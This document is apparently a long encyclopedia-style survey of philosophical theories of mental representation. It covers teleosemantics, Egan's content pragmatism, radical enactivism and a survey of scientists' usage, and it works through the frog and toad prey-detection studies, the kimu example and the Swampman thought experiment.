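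Artiga replied in the same year that teleosemantics can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation. It already allows a state to be false nearly every time it occurs, as Papineau's eagle alarms are. It does exclude a state that was false even on the occasions that explain why selection preserved the system. Artiga argued that excluding these cases isn't objectionable, and that teleosemantics isn't committed to any troubling view about colour. A defender could support this last claim by separating visual states from beliefs about them. RED may accurately represent a way of reflecting light, while people are wrong to believe that a simple quality covers the tomato. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks the mistake is in the experience itself.

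### Consciousness as the source of content

Mendelovici is among the philosophers who think that consciousness gives experience its content. When the observer in the field sees the dog, there seems to be a pale, woolly animal over there. The experience is accurate only if the world is the way it seems, and on this view no further fact about causes or selection is needed to settle what the experience is about.

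Some support for this view comes from disappointment with its rivals. In his blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero Piccinini reported a conversation with three philosophers, two of them at Rutgers University, who thought nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. One reader commented that defenders of consciousness-based theories often cite this failure, but added that an argument from failure is not very strong by itself. Another pointed out that philosophical theories usually fail.

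The view has its own difficulties. Cognitive scientists attribute content to many states that are presumably not conscious, such as the firing of a rat's place cells, so the theory must either deny that these states have content or explain how they get it from conscious ones. A convincing model of a sheep could also give an observer exactly the same experience as a real sheep, so it isn't clear how the experience alone could make the content "sheep" rather than "sheep-looking thing".

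In a 2021 book on sensory experience, Papineau answers by separating consciousness from representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a being could have conscious experiences without representing anything. How it feels to see red would then be separate from what the visual state is about, and functions could explain the latter. Critics find this hard to accept, because having a sensation of red seems to involve it seeming to the person that something is red. The dispute matters most for a conscious being without any history.

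### Egan on content as a gloss

Egan has defended her view at greatest length in *Deflating Mental Representation*, published in 2025. In a summary of the book, Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, makes three claims:

- treating a state as a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about;
- the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none;
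- people attribute content to states because doing so serves some purpose.

One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, which says that the visual system performs a calculation on the light intensities at different points in an image. In a simplified version, six neighbouring points have intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. For each of the four inner points, we add the intensities on either side and subtract twice the point's own intensity. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the change of sign shows where the intensity jumps. According to the theory, one set of physical states in the visual system corresponds to the intensities, another set corresponds to the results, and the first set causes the second in a way that matches the calculation.

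Egan calls these numbers the states' *mathematical content*. They are not specific to vision, since a system for hearing could do the same calculation on sound. To explain why the calculation helps an animal see, she adds facts about the environment, such as the fact that sudden jumps in intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. She thinks these facts complete the explanation. Scientists may also say that a state represents an edge, but this is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the calculation with the ability they set out to explain.

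The gloss also lets scientists sort the system's responses into accurate ones and mistakes. For example, a shadow across a lawn can produce the same four results as the edge of an object. The system has made a mistake if we gloss the state as "edge", but not if we gloss it as "jump in light". Egan thinks that either gloss may be better for some purpose, and that apart from those purposes the state is neither accurate nor mistaken. She would presumably say the same of the visual state that the dog causes in the observer.

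The book treats beliefs in a similar way. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) explains Egan's comparison with temperature. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, but there is no number in the room. When we say that the shepherd believes there is a sheep in the field, we use a sentence to pick out some complex of causes in the shepherd, without implying that the complex has the features of a sentence.

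Orlandi objects that we may be unable to say exactly what a state represents even though it represents something. How the mechanism in Marr's theory works, and where it operates, make "edge" and "jump in light" serious candidates for what its state represents and rule out countless others. Orlandi also denies that a state lacks genuine content just because a similar state in another system might mean something else. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and the setting.

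In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander raises what may be a deeper problem. If content depends on what theorists are trying to explain, we need to know what makes it true that they are trying to explain one thing and not another. Someone who aims to explain how vision works is already in a state with a particular content. Neander understood Egan's theory to cover only the contents that cognitive scientists attribute to inner states, so she said we would still need an account of people's own thoughts. That reading is harder to maintain now that Egan's 2025 book extends the idea of a gloss to beliefs. Egan could reply that theorists' aims are also just causal states, which make some descriptions useful to them whatever we call those states. But a description is useful if it helps someone achieve an aim, and it is difficult to say what would achieve an aim without saying what the aim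 is about.

Neander also doubts that different purposes lead to competing contents as often as Egan suggests. An ecologist can call an insect an animal's prey without supposing that the animal represents it as prey. A vision scientist and a scientist who studies movement may attribute different contents to the same state, but a single content can have two parts, one about what is there and the other about where to turn.

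Another objection concerns the vehicles, which Egan regards as real. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies point out that experimenters can't identify the vehicles just by looking into a brain. They have to search for activity that correlates with something they suspect it represents, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise their ideas about the content and the vehicle together, and may end up studying the timing of a neuron's spikes instead of their rate, or a whole population instead of one cell. Mace and Roskies therefore think it inconsistent to treat the vehicles as real while leaving content outside the theory. Egan gave a partial answer to a similar point from a reader of her summary. She said that scientists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of content, but that this doesn't mean their explanation has to mention content. This seems right,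 since a finished theory needn't include how people found it. Mace and Roskies grant that a complete theory in causal terms may be possible, but they think it would misdescribe how the science works.

Realists can also ask why some glosses work so well. Egan answers that certain states correlate with certain things in the animal's normal environment, and that these correlations explain the animal's success. As in her exchange with Shea, the two sides still disagree about whether such facts favour one content over its rivals, and the answer depends on the particular case.

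### Hutto and Myin on minds without content

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* draws a more radical conclusion from arguments like Egan's. It argues that if talk of content is only convenient labelling, the main reason for positing mental representations disappears, and we should accept that some forms of cognition have no content. Hutto and Myin defended this position in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*.

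Hutto and Myin's central argument is that information is not content, since tree rings covary with a tree's age but are not true or false of anything. A theory that starts from covariation must therefore add something that produces truth conditions, and they deny that biological functions can do this. Selection can make a beaver's dive a response to danger, so that a dive when there is no danger is misplaced, but they see no reason to add that the beaver is in a false state. In their view, content appears only with social practices, above all language, in which people hold one another to standards of truth. The shepherd's visual response to the dog would then be misplaced, and only the later judgement "that's a sheep" would be false.

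Marcin Miłkowski answered in 2015 that naturalistic theories of content had solved this problem long ago. The disagreement is partly about how much a solution must achieve. Millikan would say that a signal's truth condition is the condition that explains how responding to it helped, and it isn't obvious what more Hutto and Myin could want. Their own account must also explain how people without contentful thoughts could set up practices that create content. They can reply that such practices grow out of imitation and correction and need not begin with an agreement.

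Content also seems to explain something that the idea of a misplaced response does not. If a honeybee's dance is 10 degrees off, the other bees search about 10 degrees to one side of the nectar, and if it is 20 degrees off, they search further away. To explain this, we need to know how far the nectar is from where it would have to be for the dance to be right. Hutto and Myin could describe the same facts as a regular connection between dances and flights. But they would still need Millikan's mapping rule to say which flights have gone wrong and by how much, and that rule looks very much like an assignment of content.

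### How scientists use the word

Burge and Egan both appeal to scientific practice but describe it differently. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers to find out how they use the word "representation", recruiting them through 14,338 emails and online advertising. The survey was completed by 736 people. After exclusions, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

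Each of the survey's four studies used a short description of an experiment in which part of a brain responded to pictures of faces or other things. Participants rated six statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that the brain activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it and processed it. The fourth study covered errors, including whether the activity misrepresented the stimulus.

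| Scenario | Result for neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responds to faces | The difference had no clear effect on their answers |
| A brain area responds only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces; there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| Participants either learn or don't learn that the area is part of a larger network | This had no clear effect on their use of "represents" |
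| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | On average, they were unwilling to say "misrepresents" |

In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the brain "responded to" or "processed" the stimulus. On "represents", their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two camps. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority said yes. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to call the response to the house a misrepresentation, but the scientists were more reluctant to do so than philosophers were.

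Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and confused. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a podcast discussion (Middlebrooks, 2025), Machery explained that "unclear" means that people who use the word commit themselves to very little about what follows from it. "Confused" means that they use one word both for representations, which can be wrong, and for natural signs such as smoke, which can't. Favela would prefer that scientists abandon the concept rather than reform it. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery think that reform is unlikely to succeed, partly because philosophers have so little influence on these sciences. They have since become more interested in the possibility that a vague concept is useful, as "gene" may be when it lets different kinds of biologists talk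 to one another.

The evidence for confusion is weaker than it looks because the house scenario omits most of the information needed to settle the response's content. Participants don't learn whether the person in the experiment took the house for a face, what the rest of the brain did with the signal, or how the area came to respond to faces. Millikan, Neander and Shea would want to know some of these things before calling the response a misrepresentation. A scientist who declines to call it one may still understand that representations can be wrong.

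The third study did describe a function, but only in Cummins's causal-role sense. None of the scenarios mentioned natural selection or learning, so the survey doesn't test whether scientists would connect representation with the functions teleosemantics relies on.

It is also unclear how much it matters whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Andrew Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, points out that researchers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, so asking them whether it is one would reveal little about what the concept of a fluid contributes to their work. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, regard the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. In the podcast discussion, Rosa Cao was happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word "representation"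 for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as nobody then claims to have explained the mind.

The results count against any argument that moves directly from neuroscientists' talk of "representations" to the existence of states that can be true or false. Burge's argument is less affected, because he relies on the explanations that perceptual psychologists give, not on how people describe a recording from one brain area. The scientists' preference for causal descriptions fits Egan's view that content is not part of the theory itself, but it also fits the view that the states have contents these scientists seldom need to mention. A survey of usage cannot decide between these views, because there could be a fact about what a brain state represents even if researchers hesitate over a word.

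Scientists might still answer differently if they knew more about a state's history. The philosopher Ben Baker stressed the importance of evolution, development and learning. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubted that mentioning them would have changed the results, but agreed that the question is empirical.

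## What a frog or toad sees and whether function settles it

A hungry frog snaps at almost any small thing that moves nearby, even if it isn't food. Philosophers often use this example to compare theories of content, because the theories differ on whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it. Biologists have studied in some detail how frogs and toads detect prey, so the disagreement isn't just due to ignorance of how the animals work.

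### Recordings from the frog's optic nerve

The example goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues. They placed a frog's eye at the centre of a metal hemisphere, used magnets to move small objects around its inner surface, and recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve. They found four main groups of fibres, which responded respectively to sharp edges, small dark objects with curved boundaries, moving edges and dimming.

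The fibres that responded to small dark objects became famous. Such a fibre responded to an object 1 degree across, or about 3 millimetres on the hemisphere, but not to the straight edge of a large dark shape. It responded more to jerky movement than smooth movement. In one test, the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

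Lettvin and colleagues called these fibres "net convexity detectors", but admitted they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The photograph test doesn't favour the second name, because it shows only that the fibre responds to a small object moving against its background. They also wrote that any small moving object can fool a frog, which presumably means that the frog makes a mistake. The fibre's response to a moving pellet would be a mistake if the fibre is a "bug perceiver", but not if it is a "convexity detector", so the original paper already contained the philosophers' disagreement.

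### Strips of card and the toad's brain

In *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, Ewert (1974) describes experiments in which a common toad sat in a glass cylinder while a piece of black card circled it 7 centimetres away. He counted how many times a minute the toad turned to follow the card. Squares with sides of 5 to 10 millimetres drew the most turns, and toads turned away from squares that spanned more than 30 degrees of their field of view.

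Shape mattered as well as size. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, reported tests on 20 toads with strips that ranged from a 2.5-millimetre square to a strip ten times as long. When the strips moved lengthwise, like a worm, the toads turned towards longer ones more often, up to a limit. When they moved crosswise, like a fence post sliding past, the toads turned towards longer ones less often. The researchers measured this preference as

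(W − A) ÷ (W + A)

where W is the rate of turning towards a strip that moves lengthwise and A the rate for the same strip moving crosswise. If, to take invented numbers, a toad turned 30 times a minute towards one and 6 times towards the other, the score would be 24 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.67. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means that the toad never turns towards the crosswise strip.

They then compared the toads' turning with the firing of six classes of neuron in the retina, the thalamus and neighbouring pretectum, and the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain. A correlation of 1 would mean that, as the strips got longer, firing and turning changed in exactly the same way.

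| Class of neuron | Location | Neurons tested | Correlation with turning, crosswise strips | Correlation with turning, lengthwise strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | Tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | Tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the T5(2) cells matched the toads' behaviour closely for both kinds of movement. The R2 cells' match was only slightly worse, so the table alone is weak evidence that the retina can't pick out prey. Ewert's earlier experiments provide better evidence. Retinal cells fired almost equally for a narrow upright bar and for a square of the same height, though the toads treated the two very differently. He concluded that the retina contains no "worm-detectors".

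Later recordings from freely moving toads connect the T5(2) cells more directly with behaviour. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that such a cell fired rapidly just before the toad turned towards a strip moving lengthwise. When the strip moved crosswise, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer of the tectum that contains these cells makes a toad try to catch prey when none is there. The resulting state would be false on every theory discussed below.

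The pretectal part of the thalamus normally inhibits the tectum. After Ewert and his colleagues damaged the pretectal area, the T5(2) cells also fired strongly for crosswise strips, and the toads tried to catch the strips. A toad with this damage treats every moving object as prey and no longer flees from large ones.

These results show that the philosophers' usual description of the stimulus, "small, dark and moving", does not fit toads very well. Ewert found that white objects on a black background usually attract toads more than black objects on white. A 25-millimetre strip is also not especially small. A better description for toads would be "something narrow that moves along its own length".

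The colour of the strip also affects where a toad aims. It snaps at the front end of a black strip on a white background, but at the back end of a white strip on a black background, where it usually misses. According to Ewert, the toad aims both times at the place where the scene gets darker. If its visual state represents where the front of the moving thing is, a healthy toad that snaps behind a white strip has misperceived something, whether or not the strip is food.

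### What toads learn not to eat

Ewert chose toads partly because they are hard to condition, but they can learn to avoid harmful prey. The University of Guelph's *Toads' Taste Tolerance Put to the Test* (2013) describes an experiment in which toads ate mealworms laced with copper sulphate, which made them ill for less than a day. Some then refused mealworms but still ate crickets readily. In a much older experiment, 34 common toads that had fasted for a week were offered only honeybees, twice a day for seven days. They ate 45 bees on the first day, 18 on the third and none on the seventh. At least ten of them never ate a second bee.

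But toads don't always stop snapping when there is nothing to gain. Mesich (2022) describes earlier work with fire-bellied toads, which snapped sooner at a visual prey stimulus when doing so brought food. When the food stopped, performance declined in toads that had had a moderate amount of training, but not in those trained for longer.

This evidence bears on Buckner's theory that a state's content depends on what learning would make it track better. He distinguishes "modest" contents, which describe how a thing looks, from "ambitious" ones, which go beyond what the animal can reliably tell apart. He thinks modest contents look most promising for animals that learn very inflexibly, such as frogs. The toads that refused bees after eating one seem more flexible, while the fire-bellied toads with long training seem to fit his description of inflexible learners. So on his theory, the content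 of a toad's state may depend on the species and perhaps on the individual.

Learning can also change what a toad treats as prey. Toads regularly fed by hand become less selective, and Ewert suggests that this leads them to go after large moving things such as the hand itself. Such a toad may behave much like one with a damaged thalamus. But going after the hand has brought it food, so on a theory that counts learned success, its state could be accurate when the hand holds food. The damaged toad has no such history, and its state is false.

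### Two arguments that function leaves content open

Jerry Fodor argued that even if we knew everything about the frog's evolution, we could not say which content natural selection had given its visual state. Suppose that where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies would then have helped frogs just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Biologists could describe the detector's function either way, and what counted as a mistake by the frog would depend on which description they chose.

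The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* provides an answer. Sober's example is a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, there is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size. Although size and colour always go together in the toy, only size determines which balls reach the bottom.

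Being dark and being food also play different causal roles in the frog's case, even if they always occur together. A fly's darkness helps to explain why the frog's eye responded to it, but the frog benefited only from the fly's nutrients, which had no effect on the eye. Fodor's argument therefore fails as it stands, since two properties can always occur together without being interchangeable in an explanation of how selection worked.

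Karen Neander posed a harder problem in 1995, one that arises even if no properties always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of antelopes that evolve a new form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture. They become better nourished, healthier, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates. The new haemoglobin spreads because of all these effects, so selection favours it *for* each of them.

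The frog's detector has a similar chain of effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them. This gave the frog nutrients, which helped it survive and reproduce. Sober's distinction can't rule out any step in this chain, since each helps explain why the detector spread.

A natural reply is that haemoglobin's function is to carry oxygen, because that is the step in the chain that haemoglobin itself performs. This rule gives a different result for each part of the frog. The visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, while the prey-catching system as a whole provides food. Neander bases the content on the function of the visual system, and Millikan bases it largely on the function of the system that uses the visual state.

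Anatomy may not settle which part to choose. The T5(2) cells get their input from earlier stages of vision, and some of them send fibres towards the motor centres for the jaw and tongue. Ewert describes them as part of an interface between the senses and movement. Their activity could be the last stage of seeing the prey, the first stage of catching it, or both.

### What each theory says about a pellet

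The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes answers from philosophers other than Neander and Millikan. Nicholas Agar gives the frog's state the content "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes all the properties that contributed to selection. Manolo Martínez thinks the state represents the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which would make its content something like "fly". Marc Artiga reaches the same content by combining Martínez's idea with Millikan's theory, and extends the approach to representations that aren't about natural kinds. Bergman accepts that the content is indeterminate.

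The table applies their answers to three cases: an inedible pellet moving past a healthy frog, a scrap of meat dangling on a thread, and an experimenter's hand that a frog with a damaged thalamus attacks. It assumes that the meat looks small and dark and the frog would not normally respond to something as large as the hand.

| Philosopher | Content of the frog's state | Pellet | Meat | Hand, after damage |
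|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Accurate | Accurate | Error |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Accurate | Error |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Error | Accurate | Error |
| Martínez and Artiga | Something like "fly" | Error | Error | Error |
| Bergman | No single determinate content | No determinate answer | No determinate answer | Presumably an error, since none of the candidates fits |

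Critics of Neander's theory worry that it allows too little misrepresentation, since it implies that a healthy frog perceives the pellet correctly. Neander can reply that a damaged frog misrepresents, and perhaps so does a healthy toad that aims at the wrong end of a white strip. A wasted snap also may not require a false perception, just as someone who eats a poisonous red berry may have seen its colour and shape correctly.

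Agar and Millikan would agree about all three cases. They would differ if a damaged frog grabbed something large that it could eat. Millikan would count the frog's state as accurate because there is food in front of it, while Agar would count it as inaccurate because the food isn't small.

The weakest point of Martínez's answer is that frogs and toads don't eat only flies. Ewert lists beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes among the prey that fit the toad's preferred pattern. It is hard to find a natural kind that includes all of these but excludes things that toads don't eat. The proposal may therefore need Artiga's extension to other kinds of content even in the case it was meant to explain. On the other hand, Lettvin and colleagues describe the frog as fooled by dangled meat as well as by other small objects, which fits "fly" or "bug" better than "food".

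### Cause and benefit in the kimu

The thing that acts on a frog's eyes also feeds it, so it is easy to move unnoticed between content based on what causes the frog's visual state and content based on what benefits the frog. The cause and the benefit are separate in Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, which climb a hill to see red and so escape the snorf. A red thing on the hill causes their visual state, but they benefit because there are no predators there.

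Combining the two, as Agar does for the frog, would give the content "something red, with fewer snorf this way". This seems less natural than "small, dark, moving frog food", because redness and safety from snorf are not properties of the same object. Martínez's approach also has a problem, because no natural kind explains why the places with red things were safe. The choice is therefore mainly between Neander's "red" and Millikan's "fewer snorf this way".

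Millikan defends her answer by distinguishing the properties that a state represents from those that cause it. Without this distinction, she argues, a tortoise couldn't think that there is food in a certain direction, because being nutritious is invisible and so can't act on the tortoise's eyes. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that every mental state represents its causes, but Neander makes that claim only about perception. She could say that the tortoise sees a shape and a colour, and that some further state represents food. Whether tortoises have such a state is partly a question for biologists.

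Pietroski's experiment of placing a red flag among the snorf can't decide between the two contents, because both theories predict that the kimu will walk up to the flag. On Millikan's theory, the flag causes a state that means "fewer snorf this way", and the kimu walk towards the snorf because that state is false. Neander would say that the kimu see the flag correctly but that seeing red no longer keeps them safe. The experiment would show what causes the state, which nobody disputes, but not whether the kimu had made a perceptual error.

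### What experiments could change

Experiments with white strips count against including "dark" in what a toad represents, and those with crosswise strips show that a toad responds to more than size and movement. On a theory like Neander's, such findings help determine the content of the toad's representational state. Toads prefer worm-like strips after metamorphosis even if they have never caught prey, as Ewert notes, so individual learning can't be what first gives that state its function.

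Another useful experiment would be to record from T5(2) cells in a toad that has learned to refuse mealworms. If the cells still fired at mealworms and a later stage in the brain prevented the snap, one state would seem to represent how the mealworm looks and another whether it is good to eat. That would favour the content Neander assigns to the T5(2) cells. If the cells themselves stopped firing at mealworms, a content involving food would look more plausible.

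There are some hints of the latter result. The cells respond only weakly to a worm-like strip when a toad isn't ready to hunt, and Ewert's working hypothesis is that hand-feeding changes how cells in the tectum respond. But neither result would be decisive. Neander could say that the cells had learned to respond to a more specific appearance that excludes mealworms.

It would also help to know whether the T5(2) cells guide other behaviour. In spring, male toads turn towards females instead of prey. If the cells also guided these approaches, "food" would not explain all of the cells' successes, and Millikan's theory would have to assign them a broader content. If they guided only prey-catching, "food" would remain a good candidate.

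Once everyone agrees on what activates the cells, what they do and how they evolved, no experiment of this kind can decide whether a healthy toad is wrong about a pellet, because the remaining disagreement is about which of these facts determines the content. Neander and Peter Schulte try to settle it by asking which contents the science of vision needs. They argue that, in standard theories, vision represents an object's surface features first and hidden properties that matter for survival only afterwards. Millikan's theory seems to skip the first stage, since it implies that the frog's vision represents food without representing anything as small and dark.

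Ewert and colleagues provide some support for this argument. They say that the firing of T5(2) cells roughly reflects the probability that a stimulus fits the category "prey", but they use the toads' behaviour to find out what belongs in that category. A strip of card that moves lengthwise fits it very well, even though card isn't food. But they also call such strips "prey dummies", which suggests that the toad is looking for real prey. As with the survey of neuroscientists, the words scientists use don't show which content their explanations require.

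Bergman's view explains why philosophers who agree on the biology still disagree about the frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the indeterminacy is fairly harmless and resembles vagueness. The comparison isn't perfect, because a lead pellet is not a borderline case. It is clearly small, dark and moving, and clearly not food.

Bergman also argues that the indeterminacy doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires. This seems plausible in the pellet case. A person can believe that something looks like food and also believe that it isn't food, so these must be different states. The frog may have only one state, which selection favoured both because it responds to small, dark, moving things and because it leads to food.

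## Whether a being without a history can represent

The philosophers who disagree about the frog mostly agree that its ancestors help determine what its visual state represents. If they are right, a creature with no ancestors and no past of its own would represent nothing, even if its brain were exactly like a normal animal's.

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a creature in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. "Entirely by coincidence", the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

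It matters that Swampman forms by chance. If a machine had scanned Davidson and built a copy, the copy's brain would have its structure because Davidson's did, and someone could argue that it inherited its functions from his. But nothing about Davidson explains why Swampman has the brain he has.

Davidson himself concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he means nothing by the sound "house" because he never learned it in connection with houses. Davidson's own theory of content relied on history but not on biological functions, and he accepted what it implied about the case. Many other philosophers find this incredible and use the case as an argument against historical theories:

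1. Swampman could exist.
2. When he first appears, nothing in his brain has a history of selection, learning or use.
3. If a historical theory of content is true, no state without such a history could have content.
4. Some of Swampman's states would have content from the start.
5. Therefore, no historical theory of content is true.

Premise 4 is more plausible for some contents than for others. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) imagines a chance duplicate of himself and grants that it may be unable to think about his wife, whom it has never met. But it would be odd to deny that the duplicate can represent the water around it as wet and the bank as dry, since it will presumably climb out onto the bank. Or suppose a chance duplicate of the shepherd wanders into the field on its first night and takes a dog for a sheep. When the dog barks, the duplicate will say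 that it was wrong. On a historical theory, however, it wasn't wrong, because its visual state had no content that could be false.

The Swampman case has been very influential. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers in which the case was their main obstacle to accepting teleosemantics.

### Is the intuition mistaken?

Millikan and Neander deny premise 4. They accept that most people would credit Swampman with thoughts, but they think those people would be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare the case with water. In 1700 it was natural to think there could be water that wasn't H₂O. This was never possible, because water is H₂O, but nobody knew that yet. Similarly, they say, Swampman is possible, but a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible.

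Water is defined by its inner structure. If representation were too, Swampman would have representations, because his inner structure is the same as Davidson's. Millikan and Neander therefore need representation to be a historical kind, one whose members are defined by their history. Biology has some kinds like this. For example, Swampman isn't the child of Davidson's parents, even though he has Davidson's genes.

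Neander also tries to explain why the intuition is so strong. Swampman's eyes seem to be for seeing. Real things that are so intricately organised result from natural selection or deliberate design, so people have good reason to infer functions from appearances. She thinks this habit misleads them when they consider an object that arose by chance. She may be right about functions, but someone could agree that Swampman's eyes have no function and still think that he sees the bank.

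The intuition is harder to dismiss when something important depends on it. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* discusses an example that David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson published in 1997. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to replace parts of the brain in patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. An implant might get its functions from its designers, so suppose that an exact replica of one forms by chance in the laboratory overnight, and a surgeon uses it by accident. If the patient can now think as before, it would be absurd to complain about where the implant came from. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude that people care about what their mental states do, not how those states arose.

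A defender of the historical view could reply that the rest of the patient's brain has a normal history, so the implant might acquire functions from it. But this reply wouldn't apply to Swampman, whose whole brain is new.

### Are merely possible cases relevant?

In 2001 Papineau gave a different answer, denying premise 3. People recognise beliefs by their causal role, meaning what usually produces them and what they lead people to do. He took teleosemantics to claim only that, in the actual world, the states that play this role are products of selection. In some other possible world, states with no history might play it.

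Papineau compared the Swampman case with that of a traveller dying of thirst in an imaginary desert, who finds an oasis of clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O. The traveller would gladly drink it, but an imaginary liquid doesn't refute the chemical theory that water is H₂O. Actual cases could count against the theory, although chemists can set aside a few odd ones, such as rare molecules of heavy water, to keep it simple. Papineau agreed that teleosemantics would be false if there were many real Swamppeople.

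Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that this leaves little of the theory. They argued that if "belief" applies to whatever plays a certain causal role, Papineau's position hardly differs from analytic functionalism, the view that this role is what the word "belief" means. He only adds that the states that play the role happen to have been selected.

Peter Schulte objects that a scientific reduction has to explain how the thing being reduced behaves, and a belief's history doesn't seem to explain its causal role. Being H₂O is a better candidate for the nature of water than being the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, because it explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does. The present structure of the brain explains a belief's causal role, and Swampman's brain has the same structure.

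Schulte suggested that teleosemanticists should add to the role the idea that a false belief falls short of a standard. People already think of false beliefs this way, and a history of selection could explain where the standard comes from. Papineau is sympathetic but doesn't think this will convince an opponent. If the standard is that people really ought to believe what is true, selection can't explain it, because no "ought" follows from a function alone. If it is only a way of sorting beliefs into correct and incorrect, theories that don't appeal to history can supply one too. And if it is a standard of design, defenders of those theories will deny that it is part of the everyday idea of representation.

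### Selection as the essence of representation

Papineau's answer to Schulte led him to change his mind about Swampman. He now says Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent", so he denies premise 4, as Millikan and Neander do.

His argument is about natural kinds, whose members have many properties in common. According to Papineau, representational systems in different animals tend to share at least five features:

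- one part produces inner states and another uses them to fit behaviour to circumstances;
- the system has a range of states for a range of related circumstances;
- it can recognise the same thing from many different stimuli;
- it forms intermediate representations, such as those of edges, on the way to others;
- learning adjusts both what triggers its states and how the animal responds to them.

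A theory of the kind should explain why these features go together. Papineau's explanation is that similar selective pressures produced similar systems. Common descent can't be the reason, because eyes alone have evolved separately dozens of times. Papineau compares the systems to swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies, which share keen senses and an ability to swoop because selection shaped all of them to catch insects in the air. Schulte was asking why a particular brain state has its causal powers, which its present structure explains. Papineau thinks the nature of a kind should instead explain why the same cluster of properties keeps turning up, and in this case the explanation is historical.

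This is a good answer to the claim that only present structure could be the nature of representation. It is less convincing as a reason to exclude Swampman, who has all five features. A shared history explains why the features usually occur together, but that doesn't show that something that has them by chance falls outside the kind. Papineau accepts the parallel conclusion that nothing can be a flying insect-eater unless selection shaped it. It would be strange to deny that a bat that formed by chance and spent the night catching moths was a flying insect-eater.

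### Real creatures without the right history

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been plenty of actual cases. Suppose that a mutation gives an animal a new inner state, which occurs when snakes are near and makes her move away. She survives and passes the state on to her offspring. The state represents snakes in the offspring, because it now has a short history of selection, but it represented nothing in the mother, although she and her offspring respond to snakes in exactly the same way. Every kind of representation must have had a first owner like her. This is true even if evolution is gradual, because some animal was the first to take the last step towards representation, however small that step was.

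Unlike Swampman, the mother isn't a physical duplicate of anything that represents. Peters considers this irrelevant because the state does the same thing in her as in her offspring. But the difference weakens the intuition that her state represents. Swampman seems to have thoughts partly because he can talk and plan, whereas the mother only has a new state that makes her avoid snakes. Many people would accept that this state became a representation over several generations, with no exact starting point.

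Peters also mentions a problem that Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the mother's state represents nothing, it can't have helped her by representing snakes, so selection can't have favoured it for representing them. A teleosemanticist can accept this. The state helped her by making her move away when there was a snake, and selection favoured it for doing so. On this view, the state represents snakes because of that success, so it needn't have represented them beforehand.

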